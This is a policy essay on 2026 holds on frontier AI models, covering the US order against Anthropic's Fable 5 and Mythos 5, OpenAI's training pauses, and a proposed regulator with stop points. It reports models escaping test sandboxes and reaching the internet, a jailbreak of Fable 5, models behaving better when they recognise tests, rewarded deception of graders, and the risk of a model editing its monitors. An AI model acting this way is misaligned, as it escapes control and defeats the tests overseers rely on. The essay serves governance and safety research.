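In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models that customers were already using and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of a third. Later that year OpenAI twice chose to stop training models. No law set out how any of these holds should work, so they differed in who imposed them, at what stage and for what reason.

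| Work held | Dates in 2026 | Who imposed the hold | Who released it | Reason made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide release of Claude Mythos Preview | From April | Anthropic | Nobody, though Anthropic released a safeguarded model of the same class on 9 June | The model's hacking ability |
| Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June to 1 July | US Commerce Department | US Commerce Department | "Diversion risks", without details |
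| General release of GPT-5.6 | From 26 June, with a reported go-ahead on 8 July | OpenAI, at the government's request | The administration, according to press reports | Only that the government had asked |
| Some reinforcement learning at OpenAI | Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | OpenAI | OpenAI | A hacking incident and a new model's cyber abilities |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | OpenAI | A research model had gained limited internet access |

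### Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but restricted access to it because it was good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use the model to secure their own software.

Anthropic made this decision alone and could have reversed it. Most of the evidence also came from Anthropic, but in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed what was public. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure how much better the model was at finding them. The restriction therefore had a reasonable basis. However, it began only after Anthropic had built the model, so it did not address the risk of theft during development, the reason Anderljung and colleagues had suggested an earlier hold.

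The announcement also began the process that led to an executive order in June, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

### The June order: a review without a veto

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners", a group of early users they can choose with officials. Officials might therefore see the model well before the public does.

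The order's test covers cyber abilities, but not biological weapons or a loss of control. The order does not restrict training or a company's internal use of a model, and it gives officials no way to refuse a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that major developers might decline to take part, and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

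The section on frontier models ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. But another section preserves government departments' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### About 90 minutes to comply

Anthropic released two models on 9 June, both built on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

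Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had already spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that, according to a person close to the company, the government had also approved the release. If so, officials changed their minds within three days. Such a reversal can be reasonable when new evidence appears, and ONR can also withdraw a consent. But no public document records what the government had approved, so it is hard to tell what changed.

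Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, wherever that person was. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the order restricted internal use as well as public access. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

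This was an order to halt, not a hold point. ONR can give similar orders under LC 31, but a nuclear licensee knows this from the day it receives its licence.

Lutnick had to adapt export law to the purpose, relying on a 2018 statute about emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Both steps in his argument were new, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had apparently never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also advised, in three opinions between 2009 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not clearly have that power already.

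An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority. The department withdrew the controls at the end of June, so a court may never rule on that argument.

Export law was also poorly suited to the danger, because a trick that turned Fable 5 into a hacking tool would work as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Lutnick's letter restricted only foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners.

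### A disputed bypass

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

In July, members of a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls. He would not confirm a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for assessing such risks. Other departments had not carried out a review, and he said the law did not require one for this kind of letter.

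Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter contained no details and that officials had described the evidence only orally. It then ran its own tests of the claim. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had set the safeguards to block some requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. It argued that the bypass had let through only requests within this margin.

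If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. The tests are less reassuring about whether a small bypass might lead to a larger one. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a broad way around its safeguards. The government does not appear to have published its own assessment, so outsiders have to rely on the account of Anthropic, which wanted its product back.

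### The models return

On 26 June, Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to a list of named organisations and to Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he now considered the safeguards appropriate but had reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed offline, despite its stronger safeguards. A powerful model that only a few vetted organisations can use may still be safer than a more restricted one that anybody can try to break.

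Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. It blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but also refused more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgement applied to the old safeguards, it is harder to see why the models had to be withdrawn.

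Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In a post on X quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models but did not give its findings.

The original letter had told Anthropic to apply for a licence, but the two sides settled the matter by negotiation. Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with the tests, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick had mentioned a commitment to work with the government on future releases, so he may have been influenced by promises like these as well as by the technical fix.

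Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence. An analysis in Just Security similarly urged the Commerce Department to explain the threat and the steps that would resolve it, because private letters to single companies leave everyone else unsure of both.

### GPT-5.6: a request instead of an order

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days later, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress.

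OpenAI agreed without any published legal order. The arrangement resembles ONR's derived powers, because OpenAI had just seen the government use a stronger power on its competitor. Kessler acknowledged the connection when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

A nuclear licensee, though, knows in advance what it must submit. For GPT-5.6, neither side appears to have published the criteria for release, the results of any tests or the reason officials were satisfied. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, as calling the system "opaque, almost vibes-based" and blaming a lack of preparation and expert staff.

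A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not give approval for private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But two people familiar with the matter said in the same report that the administration had begun to choose which organisations could use the newest models. The companies had previously made that choice themselves.

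Commentators with different politics thought the government had in effect created a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached this conclusion in June, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress did so later in the summer. The center worried that a president could secretly favour allies, for example by giving one political party a new model before an election and withholding it from the other. It offered no evidence that anything like this had happened. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over an attempt to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Without published reasons for the June order, it is hard to show that this dispute did not influence it.

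### An unpublished framework

Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still secret in September, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5 before its release. The Japanese trade column *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (クラウド Watch, 2026) reports that the review does not cover models that anyone can download. If so, it leaves out the releases that are hardest to undo.

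Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing the details of a test of hacking ability could help attackers. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes that officials keep the tests classified but publish a threshold based on computing power or capability, so that developers would at least know whether they faced a review.

### OpenAI stops its own training

The government's interventions all concerned who could use a finished model. In July, models that OpenAI was still testing escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access during testing, after somebody mistakenly gave them an internet connection. A hold on public release could not have prevented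 either incident, because both happened during testing.

OpenAI disclosed on 18 August that it had slowed its work, including a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success at tasks). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own framework.

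On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the company said it needed stronger safeguards.

OpenAI also introduced a rule for stopping work in progress. Automated monitors alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Pausing when in doubt is a sensible default, but the monitoring apparently depends partly on the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found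 that this reasoning doesn't always reflect the model's real goals. OpenAI said it had designed its training to reduce that risk.

A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models, until 1 October. It had announced its new safeguards only a month earlier, so either they were inadequate or it had not fully applied them. Still, it did stop, and it later said the pause had hurt its competitive position.

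### Reviews between stages

During the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an aspiration. It doubted that AI safety cases could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

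In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a fuller system, which divides a model's life into three stages. During research, OpenAI contains the model in a sandbox. During internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment (whether the model does what its developers intend) and monitors its behaviour. After external deployment, it also has to protect against misuse by the public. A model now needs a review before staff can use it and another before release.

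日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes OpenAI's safety measures for models in development. Training takes place without an internet connection. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. Staff can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

This is closer to the nuclear system than anything the US government did in 2026, because the company has to justify each step before taking it. The review before staff use is especially valuable because most laws leave that stage to the developer. But OpenAI still judges its own justifications, and it ended both pauses on its own authority.

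### What outside assessors could establish

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the claim was correct.

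METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. An inspector in a similar position might accept the current model but would have little basis for accepting a much more capable one.

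Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In November, METR also used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers could not check much of METR's reasoning.

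OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols provide for a secure workspace on site, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a way to settle disputes. The assessors apparently cannot stop a training run or a release, so their influence will depend on what they may publish and whether OpenAI acts on their findings.

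By December, OpenAI was asking for holds that would also bind its competitors. It proposed a series of shared thresholds, and developers would have to show at each one that their safeguards were adequate before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Like Anthropic in February, it argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to the others. It wanted the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it did not specify the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

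## What regulator-controlled stop points for AI training and deployment would look like

By late 2026 OpenAI had divided its work into stages, but it decided for itself whether to pass each one. The US government had stopped two models already in use without having published any stages. To control AI as ONR controls a nuclear site, a regulator would need stages published in advance and the legal power to stop developers at each one.

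The design below is original and combines the two. No government has adopted or tested it, but published proposals supply several of its parts. *Certified Safe* (2024) modelled a scheme for AI on American aircraft certification, in which a firm needs the regulator's explicit approval, based on experiments, before it can sell a product. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers separate gates for training a model, publishing its weights and giving outsiders access through the developer's own servers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies at first only notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each one, and perhaps eventually need approval to begin.

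ONR's main contribution is a selective approach, in which the developer lists all its stages and the regulator chooses which ones need its permission to start and how formal that permission must be. In the table, a "consent" is a full permission given under a statutory power, and an "agreement" is a lighter permission given under procedures that the developer has written and the regulator can override.

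| Stage | Constrained activity | Required evidence | Internal reviewer | Form of permission | Release test | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | Starting the run | Forecast of abilities; security against theft; test plan | Senior research and safety panel | Agreement, or consent if the method is new | The company can secure and test the model it expects to get | First structural concrete |
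| Set checkpoints | Training past a stated measurement | Results so far; tests of a saved copy; incident log | A reviewer outside the training team | Agreement, or consent if results miss the forecast | Results fit the safety case | Power steps at Flamanville 3 |
| Training with tools | Letting the model run code or control software | Attempts to break the sandbox; checks of training tasks; trial of the monitors | Heads of security and alignment | Consent, or agreement if a close predecessor has passed | Barriers and monitors withstand deliberate attack | First criticality |
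| Internal deployment | Use outside the training and testing team | Abilities, planned uses, safeguards and management | Internal regulator | Consent, or agreement for familiar uses | Staff can detect and stop harmful actions | Start of normal operation |
| Limited outside access | Access for selected customers | Misuse tests; vetting of users; record of internal use | Misuse team and internal regulator | Agreement | The company can trace misuse and cut off access | None close |
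| General release or publication of weights | Access for anyone, or supply of copies | Record of limited access; for weights, tests with safeguards removed | Board safety committee | Agreement for a hosted model, consent for weights | Remaining risk is acceptable, for weights without any safeguards | None |
| Major later changes | New training, tools or access that could raise a risk | Account of the change; repeat of affected tests | Team that grades changes | From a written record to consent, by grade | The safety case still holds | Modification under LC 22 |

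Training with tools is a separate stage because from then on the model can take actions, including ones that nobody intended. In pretraining, the first and usually longest part of training, a model only predicts text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to complete tasks, many of which require it to run programs or control other software.

The nuclear comparison fails at general release, because a reactor stays on its site under its licensee's control and the licensee never distributes copies of it. Limited access is at least a familiar precaution, since ONR has found that companies should phase in AI systems to build confidence and experience.

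### Choosing what to measure

A stop point needs a measurable trigger. The simplest is the number of computing operations used in training, which a developer can estimate before training starts. The Senate bill of 2025 set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. But Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than this, often far less. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, those models included some that had advanced the frontier. A regulator relying on the 10²⁶ threshold would therefore have missed some of the models it most needed to review.

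A lower compute threshold would catch more models, but it would also become outdated as developers learned to get more from each operation. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure based on pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it assigned probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss at that point is −ln *p*. The model's loss, *L*, is the average of these losses over a large body of text, and its perplexity is e to the power *L*. A loss of 2, for example, gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model's predictions are about as uncertain, on average, as a choice between seven or eight equally likely tokens.

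Developers could agree on levels of loss and promise not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This resembles a hold point, except that each developer would release its own hold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. He also quoted a commenter who preferred it to compute because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from using compute more efficiently.

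Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives his figures for this.

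| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher (worse) than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was the more capable model. Kaplan also thought that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

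These are good reasons to combine loss with other measures. In this design, the regulator would use the amount of compute to identify upcoming runs, and loss to set the checkpoints within pretraining. The hold on training with tools would cover the improvement that loss misses. After that, the regulator could use the measures that Kaplan wants to add: overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much the model speeds up AI research. Reaching the limit on any of them would stop the work.

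The regulator could make cheating harder by keeping a private set of texts and having the developer run saved copies of the model on them. A model with a poor loss but strong results on other tests would then look suspicious. This would not work perfectly, because the regulator might discover the mismatch only after the model had become capable.

The regulator would also have to write the limits into its specification before the run began. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism would be fair of any threshold that the developer could set later.

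Chips might eventually enforce some checkpoints. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that unlock a chip for a set number of operations, after which it shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that would run a training job only if an authority had signed it. A developer could not secretly train past such a checkpoint. But counting operations does not show whether the model has become dangerous. Developers' existing chips might also lack these features, so a new regulator would at first have to depend on inspection and penalties.

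### Use inside the company

A developer can use a powerful model for months before releasing it. Kaplan's article included results for three unreleased internal models at Anthropic, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reported that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. A regulator whose powers began at release would have had no authority over any of the three.

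It is often unclear whether existing law covers internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examined more than 20 legal texts and found that most used "deploy" in a way that could be interpreted more broadly than public or commercial release. A few definitions explicitly included internal use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments on both sides for the EU's AI Act and treats the question as open. Because the meaning of "deploy" is so uncertain, a criminal penalty should not depend on it.

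The design therefore needs its own definition of internal deployment. It would begin when anyone outside the team that trains and tests the model can use it, or when the model's output can change a system the company relies on. The second condition matters for a model that does AI research by itself, because it may have no human user in the ordinary sense.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that internal systems may change faster than public ones, because no customer needs a stable version, and that regulators see far less of them. If every small update needed permission, the regulator would soon be approving models that the company had already replaced.

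It would be better for the permission to cover a level of access, for example which systems the model can reach, how many copies can run at once and how long they can work without a person checking. The developer could then update the model within those limits, provided it repeated the important tests and the results stayed within the agreed range. Giving the model more access would need a new permission.

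In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest four categories of information: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They designed these for disclosure, including private reports under California's SB 53, but a regulator deciding whether to grant permission would need much the same evidence. Usage is especially important because a copy of a model that can rewrite the company's monitoring software could do far more damage than one that answers staff questions, even if their weights are identical.

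### Reviewers before the regulator

ONR prefers to assess a safety case after the licensee has finished its own review, and an AI regulator should do the same. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 already describe such a review for reinforcement learning. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese financial news report, another employee looks for weaknesses in the training team's safety case and writes a "dissent report" with a separate estimate of the risk, to which the training team has to respond.

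The safety case then goes to senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the claims. The company must also have a plan ready to pause all affected runs if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

Giving each reviewer a veto is a good rule because one worried person does not have to persuade the rest. But the reviewers all work for a company that wants to finish the model. The dissent report may be more useful to an outside regulator, which could start with the weaknesses an insider found and check whether the answers to them were convincing.

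In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed placing independent evaluators on site, and committed the company to giving a team of them the kind of access that employees have. They would check the training process as well as finished models, and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In November 2026 he reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this work had begun.

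The evaluators could give the regulator much of its information, but they should not release the holds themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote. The same concern applies to evaluators who need a company's goodwill to keep their access. A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the evaluators and guaranteeing their access by law. The developer would still be responsible for its model, whatever the evaluators or the regulator had accepted.

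### A draft condition

These stop points would need a legal basis. The condition below assumes a law that licenses developers and names a regulator. It follows LC 19(4), which forbids a licensee from beginning a specified stage of construction without ONR's consent. A "covered model" would include every saved copy of the model and any model a developer made by training it further.

1. Before training a covered model, the developer shall divide its training, use and supply into stages and send the list to the regulator.
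2. If the regulator specifies a stage in writing, the developer shall not begin that stage until the regulator gives written consent.
3. The developer shall support each request with a safety case that its own independent reviewers have accepted.
4. A consent shall name the model, the activity and the limits to which it applies. It shall lapse if test results or incidents show that the model is outside those limits.

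The power to halt would be a separate condition:

5. The regulator may direct the developer to halt the training, use or supply of a covered model. The developer shall comply within the period stated and shall not resume without the regulator's consent.

Under paragraph 2, work stays on hold if the regulator is slow to answer. Paragraph 4 borrows from Flamanville 3, where the French regulator's agreement could lapse if a new problem required a significant remedy. This provision is more important for AI, because a model may behave unexpectedly a week after the regulator consents.

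Under paragraph 5, the regulator does not have to prove a breach, just as ONR does not have to prove one before ordering construction to stop. This is a great deal of power, and the order against Anthropic in June showed how confusing its use can be without published rules. The law should require the regulator to give written reasons within a few days and let the developer appeal while the halt remains in force. The time allowed for compliance also matters, because OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds, but a company that depends on a model for its own security might need hours to replace it safely.

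Stop points in the United States would face constitutional challenges, partly because courts might treat a model's output as protected speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that courts would uphold approval rules because their procedures protect developers who feel wronged. Written reasons and a right of appeal would strengthen that argument, though a court could still reject it.

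### One model, from the first run to release

Suppose a developer plans a model called Heron and expects to train it with 8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is below the Senate bill's threshold but enough, with better methods, to produce one of the strongest models available. The developer tells the regulator about the plan, and the regulator's rules cover Heron because of its expected ability.

The company is using the same training method as for its previous model, and the regulator has already examined the data centre and its protection against theft, so the regulator asks only what has changed and gives its agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that frontier runs are expensive and that companies already plan and check them carefully, which makes the start of a run a reasonable time to seek the regulator's agreement.

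The regulator has set one checkpoint, at a loss that the developer expects to reach halfway through pretraining. When Heron reaches that loss, the developer saves a copy, pauses the run and tests the copy. The loss is within the forecast range and the tests show nothing unexpected, so the regulator agrees to let the run continue. Pausing a training run is easier than pausing construction, because the developer can use its chips for other work and then restart from the saved copy.

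Training with tools requires the regulator's full consent, because the developer wants Heron to practise long software projects in which hundreds of copies work together, which it has never tried before. The regulator's testers attack the sandbox and find that a copy of the model could reach the internet through a server that supplies software packages. The developer closes the route, has an outside team repeat the attack, and removes some training tasks that rewarded the model for deceiving the program that marked its work. The regulator then consents.

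The company also wants to use Heron internally to design and run AI experiments overnight. This use is new, so it requires the regulator's consent. The regulator permits the experiments but not access to the code of the systems that monitor Heron, because a model that could edit its own monitors would undermine the evidence for every later step. The company can request that access later with a new safety case.

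Next, 40 selected customers receive access under an agreement. One of them finds a way round the safeguards against hacking. The developer reports it, fixes it and checks the logs for earlier use of it. The regulator then agrees to a general release on the company's own servers, where the developer can still change the safeguards or withdraw the model.

The developer decides not to publish the weights. Publishing them would require full consent and a different safety case, because anyone with a copy could remove the safeguards. The developer would have to train the refusals out of a copy itself and show that even this version was not too dangerous.

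Three months after release, the company gives Heron more training, which improves its hacking ability. Under the company's grading rules, this is a major change, so the regulator holds it until the company repeats the cyber tests. OpenAI already has a roughly similar rule for its model reports. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

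### How long would it take?

Heron needed six permissions before its general release. ONR advises nuclear licensees to allow three months for each permission. If each of Heron's took that long and none overlapped with other work, the permissions alone would take 18 months. Two more checkpoints would bring the total to two years.

AI companies do not work on that timescale. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic's three unreleased models date from August, September and November 2026. At that rate, the company would finish about a dozen more in 18 months. The comparison is a little unfair, because a company develops several models at once and some may come from the same pretraining run. But a model held for 18 months would probably be obsolete by the time it was released.

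The wait is shorter if only the novel steps need full consent. In Heron's case, these are training with tools and internal deployment. Suppose the other four steps need only the regulator's agreement, and each agreement takes ten days, as long as the French regulator took for each of the last two power steps at Flamanville 3. The total wait then falls to 222 days, or a little over seven months, with 182 days for the two consents and 40 for the four agreements.

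That is still long, but it assumes the regulator starts reading only when the previous stage has finished. At Flamanville 3, the regulator had received most of the evidence before the formal request. An AI regulator could similarly examine Heron's sandbox and monitoring plans during pretraining, leaving only the measurements of the model itself for the end. If that last part took ten days at each of the six stops, the total wait would be 60 days.

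The table assumes that the work itself takes 28 weeks: 12 for pretraining, 8 for training with tools, and 4 each for internal and limited outside use.

| Arrangement | Waiting for permission | Total time to general release |
|---|---|---|
| No stop points | None | About 6 months |
| Six full consents in succession | 18 months | About 24 months |
| Two full consents and four agreements, in succession | About 7 months | About 14 months |
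| The same permissions, assessed mostly in advance | About 2 months | About 8 months |

The last row is optimistic because it depends on the regulator having enough staff to begin early, the developer knowing months ahead what it wants to do, and the model passing first time. A developer whose sandbox failed would rightly wait longer.

Some people would not see all of this delay as a drawback. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to improve alignment. But a hold point is a poor way to delay development for its own sake. The regulator should release the hold if the evidence is good, and a government that wants slower progress should openly set a speed limit. Amodei's outline for legislation lists speed limits separately from testing and risk assessment, which seems right.

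### Blurred stages and sudden abilities

One objection is that AI development does not come in neat stages. A company may return to pretraining after reinforcement learning, combine parts of several models, or update an internal model every few days. Members of an AI team might disagree in good faith about whether they had started a new stage, whereas a construction team knows when it is about to pour concrete.

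Where the boundaries between AI stages are unclear, regulators could define each stage by what the model can access, such as the internet, and who can use it. These are easier to check than the name of a training method. Nuclear projects have had unclear stages too, as with the crane at Sizewell B, and the solution there was also to define more carefully when a stage begins. This approach works less well for checkpoints within training, because a developer could argue that a series of small runs never added up to a large one. The condition would have to count further training on the same model towards one total.

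Abilities also emerge unpredictably. A developer might pass a checkpoint with a harmless model and have a dangerous one a week later. The regulator could put the checkpoints closer together, but each extra one would add delay, and a dangerous ability could still emerge between any two of them. The design therefore does not let the model gain more freedom between checkpoints. If a dangerous ability emerges during pretraining, the model will still have no tools, and the next test may find the ability before anyone connects the model to anything.

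Unexpected behaviour is more dangerous once the model has tools. The regulator would then depend on the monitors and the power to halt, as ONR does when something goes wrong during an active test.

### Tests that may not measure the danger

The most serious objection is that the evidence may be less reliable than it is for a reactor, because an AI model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would, whereas a reactor does not behave differently when an inspector is watching. In its review of Anthropic, METR was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

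Some dangers are also hard to test for. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, hacking and loss of control, but says the company is still in the early stages of working out how to assess harmful manipulation. A regulator could easily end up holding models back only for the dangers that have good tests.

A safety case need not rest on the model's good behaviour, which partly answers this objection. At the tools stage, the developer can show that the model could not escape even if it tried, because people can test the sandbox by attacking it directly. For internal deployment, the developer can limit the model's access enough that a mistake would do little harm. The evidence then concerns barriers and monitors, which engineers understand better than the model's intentions.

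This reply becomes weaker as models become more capable. A model that is better than the testers at finding software flaws may escape from a sandbox they could not break. At some point, nobody may yet be able to produce adequate evidence for a request. The regulator would then have to refuse consent, perhaps for a long time, or lower its standard. A nuclear regulator rarely faces that choice, because engineers already know how to build an acceptable reactor. The hold could not supply the missing scientific knowledge, but it would at least make someone take the decision openly.

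### Harm before release, and weights that nobody can recall

A control on release does not prevent theft during training or an escape during testing, like the one at OpenAI in July 2026. The earlier stop points address both by requiring good security before the run starts and a tested sandbox before the model has tools. These stop points reduce the chance of harm but do not remove it, because any regulator that lets work continue accepts some risk.

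The power to halt a model is useless once its weights are published and thousands of people have copies. In this design, the regulator would treat publication as a separate step with stricter requirements than a hosted release, much as ONR pays special attention to concrete that will be hard to remove. A developer that wanted to publish could first offer the same model on its own servers for a few months and use what it learned.

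This would be a real burden for companies that routinely publish weights, and for the researchers and small firms that use them. One answer is that most published models would fall below the thresholds, but this is less convincing if the thresholds have to be lowered as training becomes more efficient.

### Would the regulator have enough people?

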